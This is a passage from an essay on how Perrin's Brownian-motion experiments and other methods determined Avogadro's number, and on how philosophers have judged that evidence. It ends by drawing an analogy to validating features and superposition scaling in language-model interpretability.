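ln(n₀/n) = (4/3)πa³ρghN/RT.

Einstein had used the same balance to derive his displacement formula, but with an imaginary force where Perrin used the grains' weight. Viscosity does not appear in Perrin's equation, because it affects how quickly the grains reach equilibrium but not their distribution at equilibrium.

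In classical thermodynamics a suspension has no osmotic pressure, so every grain denser than water should settle to the bottom, which corresponds to an infinite N in this equation. If N were very small, the counts would hardly change over a tenth of a millimetre of height. Perrin wrote that before the experiment nobody would have dared to rule out either extreme.

### Making and sizing the grains

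The equation contains the cube of the radius, so an error of 1% in the radius causes an error of 3% in N. Perrin therefore needed grains of the same size and an accurate measurement of that size. He tried some common colloids, such as ferric hydroxide, without success. He then turned to gamboge, the dried latex of an Asian tree, which painters use as a yellow watercolour. When he rubbed a piece under water, it broke up into a bright yellow suspension of tiny spheres. He later also used mastic.

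To sort the grains by size, Perrin spun the suspension in a centrifuge at about 30 turns a second, which pressed them towards the bottom of the tube with some 500 times the force of gravity. Large grains travel faster, so after an hour every grain above a certain size had reached the bottom, along with many smaller ones that had started near it. He poured off the liquid, shook up the sediment in fresh water and repeated the run until the liquid above the sediment was almost clear and the smaller grains had gone. He then did a slightly shorter run. The grains still in the liquid were nearly the same size, because they were large enough to reach the bottom in an hour but too small to reach it in the shorter time. Perrin recalled in his Nobel lecture that his most careful preparation began with a kilogram of gamboge and yielded a few tenths of a gram of suitable grains after several months of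 daily work.

Perrin found the density of the resin in two ways. He dried some of it to a glass and adjusted a salt solution until fragments neither sank nor floated, and he weighed a bottle filled with the suspension. For one batch of gamboge, the results were 1.205 and 1.207 times the density of water.

The obvious way to find the radius was to let a column of the suspension settle in a narrow tube, measure how fast the top of the cloud fell, and apply Stokes's law. Jacques Duclaux objected to this method when Perrin published his first results, because Stokes had considered a sphere falling steadily, whereas these grains moved about much faster than they fell. Perrin considered the objection legitimate and looked for a method that did not use Stokes's law.

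Perrin had noticed that the grains stick to glass in slightly acidic water. After a few hours, every grain in a thin cell was stuck to the top or bottom, so he could count them. He knew the mass of resin in a given volume, so he could calculate the mass of one grain from the count, and then its radius from its density. For his best batch, he counted about 11,000 grains and found a radius of 0.212 micrometres. Stokes's law gave 0.213. Larger grains sometimes lined up in short rows as they settled on the glass, so he could also find their radius by measuring the length of a row. For one batch of these, counting gave 0.46 micrometres, Stokes's law gave 0.45 and measuring the rows gave 0.455.

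These agreements resolved Duclaux's objection. They also counted against Henri's suspicion that Stokes's law failed for microscopic particles, because the law held for grains smaller than those Henri had used.

### Counting through a needle hole

Perrin sealed a drop of the suspension in a glass cell a tenth of a millimetre deep and viewed it from above through a powerful microscope. Only grains within about a micrometre of the level in focus appeared sharp, so he could examine one thin layer at a time by raising or lowering the microscope. But a layer contained several hundred moving grains, too many to count. He could photograph the larger ones, but not those less than half a micrometre across. To count the smaller ones, he covered most of the field of view with foil that he had pricked with a needle. He saw at most five or six grains at once through the hole, few enough to count at a glance,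 and wrote down the number every 15 seconds.

Perrin published 50 consecutive readings from each of two levels 30 micrometres apart. The lower readings begin 3, 2, 0, 3, 2 and total 106 grains, while the upper ones begin 2, 1, 0, 0, 1 and total 46. The ratio of upper to lower is 0.43, but with so few grains chance could easily shift it by nearly a fifth, so he needed thousands of readings.

The grains began evenly spread and became more crowded near the bottom. After about three hours the ratio of grain concentrations between levels stopped changing, and it was the same after 15 days. Protozoa got into some of the cells and stirred the grains up again. Perrin waited two or three days for them to starve, and the grains then returned to their earlier distribution. This is good evidence that he was observing a true equilibrium and not grains that were still slowly settling.

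His best batch, with a radius of 0.212 micrometres, gave these results from 13,000 grains:

| Height above the bottom (micrometres) | Relative number of grains | Nearest steady decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 47 | 48 |
| 65 | 22.6 | 23 |
| 95 | 12 | 11.1 |

In the last column each number is 0.48 times the one above it. Under kinetic theory, the factor must be the same at every step, and the counts agree well with that. The theory gives the value 0.48 only if we already know N. If we take N from the gas estimates, which ran from 40 to 120 × 10^22, the theory predicts from 30 down to 3 grains at the top for every 100 at the bottom, and Perrin found 12.

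The top and bottom counts are enough to calculate N. A sphere of radius 0.212 micrometres has a volume of 3.99 × 10^-20 cubic metres. The resin was denser than water by 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre, so the weight of a grain less its buoyancy is 8.09 × 10^-17 newtons, and lifting it through the 90 micrometres between the two levels takes 7.28 × 10^-21 joules. At 20 °C, RT is 2,437 joules per mole, and the natural logarithm of 100/12 is 2.12. Therefore

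N = (2,437 × 2.12) / (7.28 × 10^-21) ≈ 71 × 10^22.

Perrin's own figure was 70.5 × 10^22, which is what the calculation gives with a radius halfway between his two measurements.

This is about 17% above the modern value, and chance error in the counting can't explain the difference. If he took equal numbers of readings at the four levels, counting 13,000 grains would leave a chance error of only about 2% in N. With the modern N, he should have found 16 or 17 grains at the top for every 100 at the bottom. A radius 5% too small would explain the whole discrepancy, but his two measurements of the radius differed by only half a percent. Either both were too small or the error came from something else, and we can't tell which from his published figures. He thought then that only patience and time limited the method's accuracy, and that it could eventually give the mass of an atom as precisely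 as the mass of the Earth.

### Changing the grains and the liquid

A single suspension can't test the theory very severely. The counts might fail to decrease steadily, but if they do decrease steadily, the equation will always yield some value for N, because N is the only unknown. More precise counting would only add decimal places to that value. The harder test is whether a different suspension gives the same one, and Perrin had done six series by 1909:

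| Resin | Radius (micrometres) | Density above that of water (g/cm³) | Grains counted | N (× 10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamboge, poorly washed | 0.14 | not given | 3,000 | 50 to 80 |
| Gamboge, uneven sizes | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3,000 | 75 |
| Gamboge, impure | 0.29 | 0.30 | 3,000 | 65 |
| Gamboge | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4,000 | 72 |
| Mastic | 0.52 | 0.063 | 7,500 | 70 |
| Gamboge, most uniform | 0.212 | 0.2067 | 13,000 | 70.5 |

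Several of these series are crude, but they are informative because the grains differ so much. If the bridging assumption were false and a grain's mean energy increased in proportion to its radius, the mastic grains would have given less than a third of the N that the smallest gamboge grains gave. A measurement uncertain by 20% or 30% can easily rule that out.

Perrin and his collaborators later used sugar solution and glycerol as well as water, and temperatures from −9 to 60 °C. In glycerol the mastic grains were lighter than the liquid, so they collected at the top of the cell instead of the bottom, as the equation requires when ρ is negative. N stayed about the same throughout, and the most careful later measurement gave 68 × 10^22.

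Steady counts and a constant N show only that the resin grains behave like a gas whose particles all have the same mean energy, so a sceptic could accept both results and still not believe in molecules. The evidence for molecules is that this energy matches the value kinetic theory had already assigned to a gas molecule. Perrin's estimate of N from the properties of argon was 62 × 10^22, and he thought it might be wrong by 30%, so at this stage the two energies were known to agree only roughly.

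### Measuring how far the grains moved

Henri's measurements, which disagreed with Einstein's formula, came out at about the same time as Perrin's first counts. Perrin was struck that other French physicists decided without hesitation that Einstein's theory was wrong or incomplete, but still believed that molecules caused Brownian motion because the height experiment had just supported it. They supposed that an unjustified hypothesis had slipped into Einstein's reasoning. Their suspicion was reasonable, given that only one of the two experiments used grains of known size.

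Henri had only estimated the size of his grains, so Perrin thought it worth repeating the measurement with his own. His student Chaudesaigues used a camera lucida, an attachment that makes the microscope image appear on a sheet of paper, and marked the position of a grain every 30 seconds for two minutes. In the better of two series, each with 50 grains of radius 0.212 micrometres, the mean squared displacements along one axis after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds were 45, 86.5, 140 and 195 square micrometres. If the first value had grown in exact proportion to time, the next three would have been 90, 135 and 180. This series gave an average of 68 × 10^22 for Avogadro's number, N. The other was much rougher, with values between 59 and 89 × 10^22 for the different intervals.

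Henri had also reported that traces of acid reduced the movement to about a ninth, which no theory like Einstein's could explain. Perrin found that acid made no appreciable difference as long as the grains were far from the glass. Acid makes the grains stick to glass, so Henri may have been watching grains too close to it.

Einstein's theory also assumes that the movement is completely irregular, and Langevin suggested a way to check this. Perrin took 365 displacements of mastic grains and redrew them all from a common starting point, so that their ends scattered like shots around a target. He then counted the ends in each range of distances from that point and compared the counts with those expected from the laws of chance. Among the results were 24 displacements shorter than 2 micrometres against an expected 27, 90 between 4 and 6 micrometres against an expected 84, and 20 between 12 and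 14 micrometres against an expected 14. Over the whole set, the differences are about as large as chance would produce.

Over several series, Perrin and his collaborators varied the volume of the grains by a factor of about 70,000 and the viscosity of the liquid by a factor of 125. In his Nobel lecture he gave the values of N as between 55 and 72 × 10^22. The 1909 memoir also contains some higher values, including 94 × 10^22 from a preliminary set of rather uneven grains, 77 × 10^22 from a set of 200 mastic grains and 78 × 10^22 from two very large grains. A simple average of the gamboge series came to 70 × 10^22, while weighting each value by the number of measurements behind it would have given 68.7 × 10^22. Perrin preferred the simple average because small errors in marking a grain's position look like extra movement, which lowers N, and they matter most over the short intervals that supplied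 most of the data. That is a fair reason, but the simple average was also closer to his result from the height experiment.

Perrin's most careful displacement measurements gave 69 × 10^22 for N, which was too large because the grains had started only 6 micrometres above the bottom of the cell. A nearby wall slows the grains down, which makes the displacements smaller and the calculated N larger. Einstein's derivation neglects the walls, as Perrin had pointed out in 1909, because it treats the liquid as extending a long way in every direction. Perrin had compared large grains in a cell 1 millimetre deep with others in a cell a tenth as deep, and judged that they moved in the same way. René Costantin found the slowing later, when he repeated the displacement measurements in cells only a few micrometres thick. Measurements away from the walls gave 64 × 10^22.

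This correction brought the displacement result to within about 6% of the modern value, but it made Perrin's two main methods agree less well. The heights had given 68 and the displacements 69, and the correction lowered the second figure to 64. Part of the earlier agreement was therefore accidental, and anyone who judged accuracy by how closely the methods agreed would have preferred the worse number. The difference between 64 and 68 is still small compared with the threefold range of the gas estimates, so the correction did not weaken the case for the theory.

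Costantin also studied suspensions so concentrated that they no longer obeyed the simple gas laws. He found that they followed van der Waals's equation for compressed gases, which gave an N of 62 × 10^22. Measurements of how the number of grains in a small volume fluctuated by chance gave about 60 × 10^22.

### Spheres that turn

Molecular impacts should also make a grain rotate. Einstein derived a formula for this in 1906, in which the mean squared angle of rotation about an axis in time t is

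⟨θ²⟩ = RTt/(4πηa³N).

Einstein did not expect anyone to be able to test his formula for rotation. A sphere 1 micrometre across should turn by about 100 degrees in a second, too quickly to follow, and a perfect sphere looks the same however it turns. But the mean square angle is inversely proportional to the cube of the radius, so much larger spheres should turn slowly enough to watch.

Perrin made them by letting pure water flow slowly underneath a solution of resin in alcohol. Where the two liquids met, the resin gradually came out of solution and formed clear spheres, typically about 10 micrometres across. Many had small internal flaws that he could use as markers. The spheres sank to the bottom of the cell, so he had to dissolve something in the water to match their density. Nearly everything he tried, even sugar, made them clump together. Urea did not, and in a 27% solution some of the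 spheres floated freely.

Perrin recorded the positions of the flaws in spheres about 13 micrometres across, minute by minute, and calculated how far each sphere had turned. About 200 rather rough measurements gave a typical rotation about one axis of 14.5 degrees per minute. Einstein's formula gives 14 degrees with the N that Perrin had already found from the height experiment. Conversely, the measured rotation gives an N of 65 × 10^22. Nobody had previously known even roughly how large the effect would be.

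The formula for rotation requires a grain's energy of rotation about an axis to equal its energy of motion along one, so the result supported the equal sharing of energy that Perrin had been hesitant to assume. This support was limited to visible spheres and did not resolve the problem with the specific heats of gases. But the spheres were about 100,000 times as heavy as his smallest gamboge grains, and over such a range even a slight dependence of energy on mass would have been detectable. If the mean energy had increased only as the tenth root of the mass, the spheres would have given less than a third of the N that the smallest grains gave. Two hundred rough angle measurements were enough to exclude this because they extended the comparison to a very different mass, which even precise measurements on grains of a single size could not have done.

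## Agreement on Avogadro's number and what it justified

Perrin's values for N agreed well with one another, but they all came from resin grains and depended on the assumption that a grain has the same mean energy as a molecule. If the grains' mean energy had been half that of a molecule, measurements of their heights and displacements would both have given twice the true value of N, and so would still have agreed.

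We can see this by eliminating N. Solving the height equation for N/RT and putting the result into Einstein's displacement formula gives

⟨x²⟩ = 4a²ρght / (9η ln(n₀/n)).

The equation no longer contains N or the temperature, and Perrin could measure everything on the right-hand side from the grains and the liquid. For his grains of radius 0.212 micrometres, in water at 17 to 20 °C, the right-hand side comes to between 191 and 206 square micrometres after two minutes. Chaudesaigues had measured 195. This agreement supports Einstein's reasoning about suspended grains, but it doesn't show that molecules exist.

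In *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories*, Coko distinguishes "robust" results, which stay the same when experimenters vary the set-up, from "multiple-determined" results, which independent procedures also reach. Perrin had shown that his value for Avogadro's number, N, was robust by changing the resin, the liquid and the size of the grains. To connect the grains with molecules, he needed values of N from phenomena that did not involve grains.

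Coko's *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* describes an article Perrin wrote in 1901, seven years before he had a result of his own. Perrin argued that kinetic theory's success with gases was weak evidence for molecules, because physicists had constructed its hypotheses to explain gases. He thought similar molecular magnitudes from very different phenomena would be much stronger evidence.

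### Other ways to count molecules

Lord Rayleigh explained the blue of the sky as sunlight that air molecules scatter sideways. For air of a given density and refractive power, the amount of scattered light is inversely proportional to Avogadro's number, N, so fewer, larger molecules would make a brighter sky. In 1909 the only usable measurements, from the summit of Monte Rosa, put N between 30 × 10^22 and 150 × 10^22. Later measurements gave 65 × 10^22. A fluid near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, also scatters light and turns milky, because its density varies by chance from place to place, by an amount that depends on N.

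Black-body radiation, the light inside a heated cavity, gave another value of N. Max Planck's formula for its spectrum contains a constant equal to R/N, so fitting the formula to the measured spectrum gives N.

N can be calculated by combining the charge on droplets with a measurement from electrolysis. It takes about 96,500 coulombs of electricity, a quantity called F, to release one gram of hydrogen, which contains N atoms. If every hydrogen ion carries the same charge e, then Ne = F. The American physicist Robert Millikan watched single charged droplets rise and fall between electrified plates and found that their charges were whole multiples of one value, about 1.63 × 10^-19 coulombs. Dividing F by this value gives an N of 59 × 10^22.

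Radioactivity comes closest to ordinary counting. Radium emits alpha particles, each of which becomes an atom of helium. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the particles one at a time, and their figures imply that a gram of radium, together with its short-lived products, emits about 4.3 × 10^18 a year. Rutherford and Bertram Boltwood found that the same quantity of radium produces about 0.156 cubic centimetres of helium a year. A mole of gas fills about 22,400 cubic centimetres, so

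N = (4.3 × 10^18) × 22,400 / 0.156 ≈ 62 × 10^22.

The values below are the ones that Perrin gave in his Nobel lecture. The modern value is 60.2.

| Phenomenon | N (× 10^22) | Uses equal sharing of energy? | Uses Stokes's law? | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas viscosity | 40 to 120 | No | No | Molecules are elastic spheres |
| Grains: heights | 68 | Yes | Not necessarily | Dilute grains obey the gas laws |
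| Grains: heights, concentrated | 62 | Yes | No | Van der Waals's equation |
| Grains: chance variations in number | 60 | Yes | No | Smoluchowski's theory of fluctuations |
| Grains: displacements | 64 | Yes | Yes | Movement is irregular |
| Grains: rotation | 65 | Yes | Yes, in its form for rotation | Movement is irregular |
| Light: fluids near the critical point | 75 | Yes | No | Theory of fluctuations |
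| Light: blue of the sky | 65 | No | No | Molecules scatter light independently |
| Light: gases in the laboratory | 65 | No | No | Molecules scatter light independently |
| Black-body radiation | 64 | In part | No | Planck's formula |
| Charge on droplets | 61 | No | Yes, corrected | All ions of one kind carry equal charges |
| Radioactivity | 62 to 70 | No | No | Each alpha particle becomes one helium atom |

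Some of the twelve rows rest on shared assumptions, so they are not twelve independent measurements. If grains did not have the energy of molecules, all five grain values would be wrong by a similar factor. A failure of Stokes's law would affect both the displacements and the droplets. The values from the blue of the sky, the droplets and radioactivity do not depend on the assumption about the grains' energy, and the value from radioactivity does not depend on Stokes's law either. If the grains had had half a molecule's energy, they would have given about 120 × 10^22, while radioactivity gave 62 × 10^22. The agreement between the grain and radioactivity values therefore tested the assumption about energy, which the grain measurements alone could not do.

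Perrin thought the whole set of agreements made molecules at least as certain as the principles of thermodynamics.

### Where the agreement was weaker than it looked

Perrin's treatment of Millikan's result shows how the choice of a correction can produce such agreement. Millikan's droplets were so small that they partly slipped between the air molecules and fell faster than Stokes's law predicts. The size of the correction depends on whether molecules rebound from the droplet as they would from a polished surface or a rough one. Millikan chose the correction that made his different droplets agree, which brought their widely varying charges to within about 1% of one another and gave an N of 59 × 10^22.

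In his book *Atoms*, published in French in 1913, Perrin doubted that a result with such a large correction could be as precise as Millikan believed. At his suggestion a colleague, Roux, timed the same tiny sphere falling in air and in a liquid, where Stokes's law needs no correction. Roux's measurements supported treating the surface as polished and gave 69 × 10^22, to within 5%. Perrin applied Roux's correction to Millikan's data, which raised Millikan's value to 65 × 10^22, and adopted 67 × 10^22 as the mean for the method.

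Roux's experiment was a sensible check. But Millikan's original value was within 2% of the modern one, and each of Perrin's steps moved the figure further from it and closer to the 68 he had obtained from grains. Perrin wrote in the book that Roux's result was practically identical with his own, but by 1926 he was quoting 61 for the droplets.

Coko calls determinations "genetically independent" when investigators don't adjust their results to match one another. The evidence at the end of 1908 was better in this respect, although the values agreed less closely. In units of 10^22, work on ions at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge had given between 43 and 96, Planck 61, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz 77, Rutherford between 62 and 77, and Perrin 70.5. Perrin considered himself lucky that most of these investigators had worked at the same time without knowing one another's results, so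 nobody could suspect them of adjusting their work to reach a common answer.

Perrin's evidence included discordant results, though Coko also lists their absence among the strengths of his case. In his 1909 memoir, Perrin estimated N from the speed at which ions drift through water. Silver gave a tolerable value of about 85 × 10^22, but potassium gave about 30 × 10^22 and caesium about 25 × 10^22. He concluded that either Stokes's law was beginning to fail for objects as small as ions, or a potassium atom was much smaller as an ion in water than in the metal. He admitted that only a second measurement, made without Stokes's law, could decide between the two. He added that a few years earlier nobody would have dared to say that such figures disagreed. Better methods had made it possible to recognise a bad value, and the bad values did not force anyone to abandon molecules.

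### Ostwald, Poincaré, Mach and Duhem

Ostwald, who had wanted to replace atoms with energy, announced his change of mind in the preface to the 1909 edition of his textbook of general chemistry. He cited the isolation and counting of ions in gases by J. J. Thomson and others, and experiments, most conclusively Perrin's in his view, showing that the Brownian motion of suspended grains met the requirements of kinetic theory. These two lines of evidence were enough to convince him without the full list of routes to N.

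The mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré was a different kind of sceptic. In 1902 he called the atomic constitution of matter an "indifferent hypothesis", which scientists might use as poets use metaphors, provided they knew what it was worth. Demopoulos (2017), in *On Theories*, quotes Poincaré in 1912, comparing Perrin's count of molecules with a count of 65 × 10^22 from another method. Poincaré said that "there is cause for wonder", especially as more than a dozen entirely independent processes led to the same result. He pointed out that if a gram contained more or fewer molecules, the brightness of the blue sky and the radiation from hot bodies would be different.

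"Entirely independent" was an exaggeration, as the table shows, but Poincaré had thought about independence with some care. He noted that a new phenomenon may be so closely related to an old one that any hypothesis explaining the old one must also explain the new one. Unlike success of that kind, a numerical coincidence between unrelated phenomena impressed him, because chance could not account for it. On Demopoulos's reading, Poincaré's philosophy did not change in 1912. He had always valued relations between measurable quantities and distrusted hypotheses whose only merit was explanatory, and Perrin's work had turned molecules from such a hypothesis into a matter of measurable relations.

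Neither Mach nor Duhem changed his mind in print. In 1910, Mach replied to Planck that if belief in the reality of atoms was so essential, he would give up the physicists' way of thinking and hand back his scientific reputation. When Duhem reissued his book on the aim and structure of physical theory in 1914, he wrote in a new preface that neither the debates nor the discoveries since the first edition had given him any reason to doubt its principles.

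Neither of them argued that Perrin had measured badly, and they did not need to. Mach had long held that physicists should gradually replace "indirect descriptions", which go beyond what anyone can observe, with direct ones. Perrin explained how to do this for his own results in a passage that Mayo (1986) quotes in *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*. He observed that eliminating N from the 13 equations used to determine it leaves 12 that contain only perceptible quantities. The relation between heights and displacements at the start of this section is of this kind. Others connect the viscosity of gases with the colour of the sky, or the decay of radium with the movement of resin grains.

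A follower of Mach could therefore keep every measurement and do without molecules, but would be left with 12 separate laws and no explanation of why they all hold, whereas an atomist can connect them with one number, N. Mach and Duhem would not have minded, because they did not think physics should supply such explanations. More measurements of N would not have changed their minds, so we can learn little about the quality of the evidence from their refusal. We can learn more from Ostwald and Poincaré, because both had said what evidence was missing and then recognised it when it arrived.

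### From agreement to atoms

Philosophers still disagree about why Perrin's results were good evidence for atoms. Wesley Salmon and Nancy Cartwright both start from how unlikely it would be for different experiments to agree on Avogadro's number by chance. If several witnesses who have never met describe the same accident, the best guess is that it happened. Salmon reasoned that the experiments' results must likewise have a common cause, the existence of atoms and molecules. Cartwright is more cautious because she thinks several incompatible theories can usually explain the same facts equally well. But she accepts inferences from effects to causes, and she thinks Perrin made one. On her account, he was unsure of some of the models behind his calculations, but the agreement would have been a strange coincidence if each result had been an artefact of its own experiment.

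Mayo replies that this argument rules out chance and error but doesn't identify the cause. If photographs of a certain person always show a halo around the head, whatever the camera and whoever develops the film, the halo is no accident, but it might come from a mirror, a stained-glass window or some remarkable power of the person. Agreement on N likewise shows that the phenomena have a real connection without showing what that connection is. Similar estimates of molecular size had existed well before Perrin, and some physicists had taken Brownian motion to show that molecules move in a coordinated way, not at random.

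On Mayo's account, evidence supports a hypothesis when the result would be very likely if the hypothesis were true and very unlikely if it were false. Perrin met this requirement in two steps. He first checked that the displacements of 500 gamboge grains were as irregular as the laws of chance require, using tests that would probably have revealed any coordination. He compared the resulting N with the value that kinetic theory predicted only afterward. Mayo points out that some experiments gave nearly the right N although their assumptions had failed, so agreement alone could not have validated those assumptions. One example is the value of 69 × 10^22 that Perrin got from grains too near the bottom of the cell.

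Mayo's first step rules out currents and coordinated movements, but it is weaker evidence for molecules than she suggests. Any large number of small independent pushes produces the same bell-shaped distribution of displacements, whatever their source. The case for molecules in particular has to come from the second step, the match with numbers from gases and elsewhere, which is the agreement Mayo wanted to rely on less.

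Peter Achinstein relies mainly on nineteenth-century work that had gradually ruled out other causes of Brownian motion, such as vibrations and convection currents, and so had already made molecules the likely explanation. Perrin's results were then what one would expect if molecules existed. Van Fraassen objects that Achinstein's premises make atoms at least as likely as not before Perrin's work, and that Achinstein concludes only that Perrin's results made them more likely.

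Stathis Psillos makes the role of the starting probability explicit. Let p be the probability of the atomic hypothesis before the measurements. Let f be the probability of getting the measured N if the hypothesis is false, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is true. The probability after the measurements is then

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose experiments were certain to agree on the number of molecules in a mole if molecules exist, and had a probability f of 1/100 of agreeing if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, agreement would raise a hypothesis with a prior probability p of 10% to 92%, but one with a prior of 0.1% to only 9%. According to Chen and Hricko's *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Psillos thinks that the agreement between methods made f very small and that the elimination of rival causes kept p from being very low. Nobody disputes the theorem, but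 it is much harder to say how likely the experiments would be to agree if there were no molecules.

### Perrin's hard elastic balls

Perrin's calculations used a model of hard elastic spheres that other research had already discredited. Van Fraassen adds that critics had found the model self-contradictory, because a ball that cannot be squashed cannot spring back. Perrin knew that atoms were not simple balls. In *Atoms* he suggested that an atom might be a positive sun surrounded by negative planets, and he reported that a mercury atom can lose as many as eight electrons.

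This creates a difficulty for Psillos. If the atomic hypothesis includes the hard spheres, its probability was close to zero from the start, and the formula above can't make it probable. If the hypothesis is only that matter consists of separate particles, the error about spheres doesn't count against it. But Chen and Hricko reply that this idea had achieved little until nineteenth-century chemists added a great deal to it, so they doubt that it explains enough to deserve a respectable p. Salmon faces a similar choice in describing his common cause, between a detailed account of molecules that was false and a less detailed one that explains less. Mayo has less trouble because she asks readers to accept only that random molecular collisions cause the movement, not the full kinetic theory.

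Coko points out, as other accounts tend not to, that Perrin used the agreement to defend his assumptions as well as his value for Avogadro's number. These assumptions included the equal sharing of energy, the extension of the gas laws to grains, Stokes's law and the reliability of his own methods of sizing and counting. He could not have established each of these separately. Duhem had argued in the 1890s that an experiment in physics never tests a single hypothesis, and Coko thinks Perrin's strategy can directly answer this argument. If two procedures that rest on different assumptions give the same value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the assumptions behind either were badly wrong.

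The hard spheres were also an assumption, so the agreement cannot have vindicated everything that went into the calculations. A reasonable rule is that the agreement supported an assumption to the extent that N would have come out differently if the assumption had been false. It strongly supported the assumed energy of the grains, because halving that energy would have doubled N. The shape of molecules does not appear in the height equation, so the heights provide no evidence about it. The way molecules rebound from the droplets had a smaller effect on N. Millikan's N was 59 or 65 × 10^22, depending on whether molecules were assumed to rebound as from a polished surface or a rough one. Both values agreed well enough with those from the other routes, so the agreement was too loose to settle how molecules bounce.

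Chen and Hricko take the narrowest view of what Perrin confirmed. They hold that determining the number of particles in a given quantity of matter is a good reason to believe the particles exist, because separate things can be counted. In their view, Perrin's work therefore confirmed that every substance consists of molecules and that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of them. It did not confirm the false claim that the atoms of an element are identical and indivisible. It also did not confirm kinetic theory or Einstein's theory, since Perrin used both to calculate the number.

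This fits the hard spheres well, but it understates how much the instruments were needed. The grain experiments measure an energy, which gives a count of molecules only if a molecule has the same energy as a grain. Anyone who accepts the count must therefore accept that part of kinetic theory as at least roughly true. The radioactive method is closer to what Chen and Hricko have in mind, because Rutherford and Geiger counted separate events.

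Robert Hudson denies that the variety of methods mattered much. As Chen and Hricko summarise his view, Perrin trusted the height measurements most and used their value to calibrate the other methods. The episode with Millikan's droplets fits this account well. His account is less convincing for 1908, when other estimates of N already existed and Perrin's new method needed their support.

Van Fraassen thinks all these philosophers have misdescribed the achievement. He argues that Perrin assumed from the start that matter is made of particles, and used kinetic theory throughout. In his view, Perrin completed a century-long project to connect every important quantity in the theory with measurement, which gave physicists a good reason to stop looking for an alternative to atomic models. He does not think the science also required them to believe that atoms exist. Demopoulos agrees that measurement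 was important, but he also endorses belief in atoms. He thinks that measuring a molecule's properties in several independent ways gives us access to molecules themselves, even if our theories about them are partly false.

Demopoulos's conclusion seems more reasonable for a physicist in 1913, provided we describe molecules only as far as the evidence allowed, as separate particles with a known mean energy, about 6 or 7 × 10^23 of them in a mole. Van Fraassen is right that someone could accept all the measurements and still say only that the theory fits.

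### Three conditions

Van Fraassen's account is useful even to people who reject his view of atoms, because it sets out what the measurements had to achieve. He takes two conditions from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who published them in 1927, and a third from the philosopher Clark Glymour. Determinability requires that measurements, combined with the theory, can determine every important quantity in it. Concordance requires that different ways of determining the same quantity give the same value. Possible refutation requires that the same measurements could have contradicted the hypothesis.

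Physicists have always measured with the help of theory, though this may look like cheating. Followers of Descartes complained that Newton's masses and forces were occult qualities, since nobody observes anything except lengths and times. The Newtonians could reply with an experiment such as Atwood's machine, in which two weights, M and m, hang from a cord over a pulley. By Newton's laws, the heavier weight, M, falls with an acceleration of (M − m)/(M + m) times that of free fall. If its acceleration is a fifth that of free fall, M is one and a half times m. The experimenter observes only lengths and times, and needs Newton's laws to calculate the ratio of the masses from them.

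If a theory is used to interpret its own evidence, the evidence might seem bound to agree with it. Glymour added his condition to prevent this, and van Fraassen illustrates it with the gas law, PV = RT, where R is a constant that the law does not specify. Suppose we first measure a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30, in convenient units. The law then gives R = 6/30 = 0.2. (Van Fraassen prints 5, the reciprocal.) This measurement could not have contradicted the law, because any three numbers would have given some value for R.

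A second measurement finds a pressure of 3, a volume of 1 and a temperature of 15, so R = 3/15, which is again 0.2. If the thermometer had shown 11, R would have been 3/11, or about 0.27, and no single value of R would have fitted both measurements. The gas law could therefore have failed the test, even though the experimenter used it to calculate R. The first measurement satisfies determinability, and the second satisfies concordance. Possible refutation is satisfied because the thermometer could have shown 11, and the agreement on 0.2 supports the law because this condition is met.

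Chemistry alone could not make N determinable. Measurements of gas viscosity gave a rough value, and Perrin's observations of suspended grains gave a much better one. Knowing N also made it possible to calculate other quantities that could not be determined before. With Perrin's 1909 value of 70.5 × 10^22, an oxygen molecule weighs 32/N, or about 4.5 × 10^-23 grams, and the charge on a hydrogen ion is F/N, or about 1.4 × 10^-19 coulombs.

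The measurements of Avogadro's number, N, agreed only approximately. Apart from the value from the viscosity of gases, those in Perrin's lecture run from 60 to 75 × 10^22, and the most important agreements were between methods that shared few assumptions. In *Atoms*, the book that set out his case for atoms, Perrin also welcomed a less well-supported idea, Pierre Weiss's "magneton". This was a supposed universal unit of magnetism, which Weiss had inferred because the magnetic strengths of different atoms seemed to be whole multiples of one number. The magneton had a measured value and a little support from a model of spectral lines, but it lacked the range of independent measurements that supported N, and physicists later gave it up.

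The atomic hypothesis easily met the requirement that it could be refuted, because many possible results would have contradicted it, in other experiments as well as those on grains. If a mole contained a tenth as many molecules, the sky would be about ten times as bright for air of the same density. Dumas's measurements of vapour density did count against Avogadro's hypothesis for a time.

The three conditions require a quantity that a second, different measurement could contradict. They do not require anyone to see the entity or picture it correctly, and van Fraassen does not claim that they are sufficient for a sound theory. For a feature in a neural network, the quantity might be its direction, its strength or its effect on the output. Training a sparse autoencoder on any set of activations will produce some dictionary of latents, so a sparse autoencoder that returns one has so far done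 only what the first gas measurement did.

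## Superposition and the rate at which error falls with model width

Einstein began with an assumption about invisible molecules and derived a distance that anyone with a microscope could measure. The nearest equivalent for features is a prediction about how quickly language models improve as they grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) assumed that models store far more features than they have dimensions, and derived that one part of a model's error should halve whenever its width doubles. Researchers can check this without identifying any individual feature.

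The error here is the model's loss. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law, meaning that part of it is proportional to 1/m^α, where m is the width and α is the exponent. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) group these scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which were also found by measurement before anyone could derive them.

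### Storing features in too few dimensions

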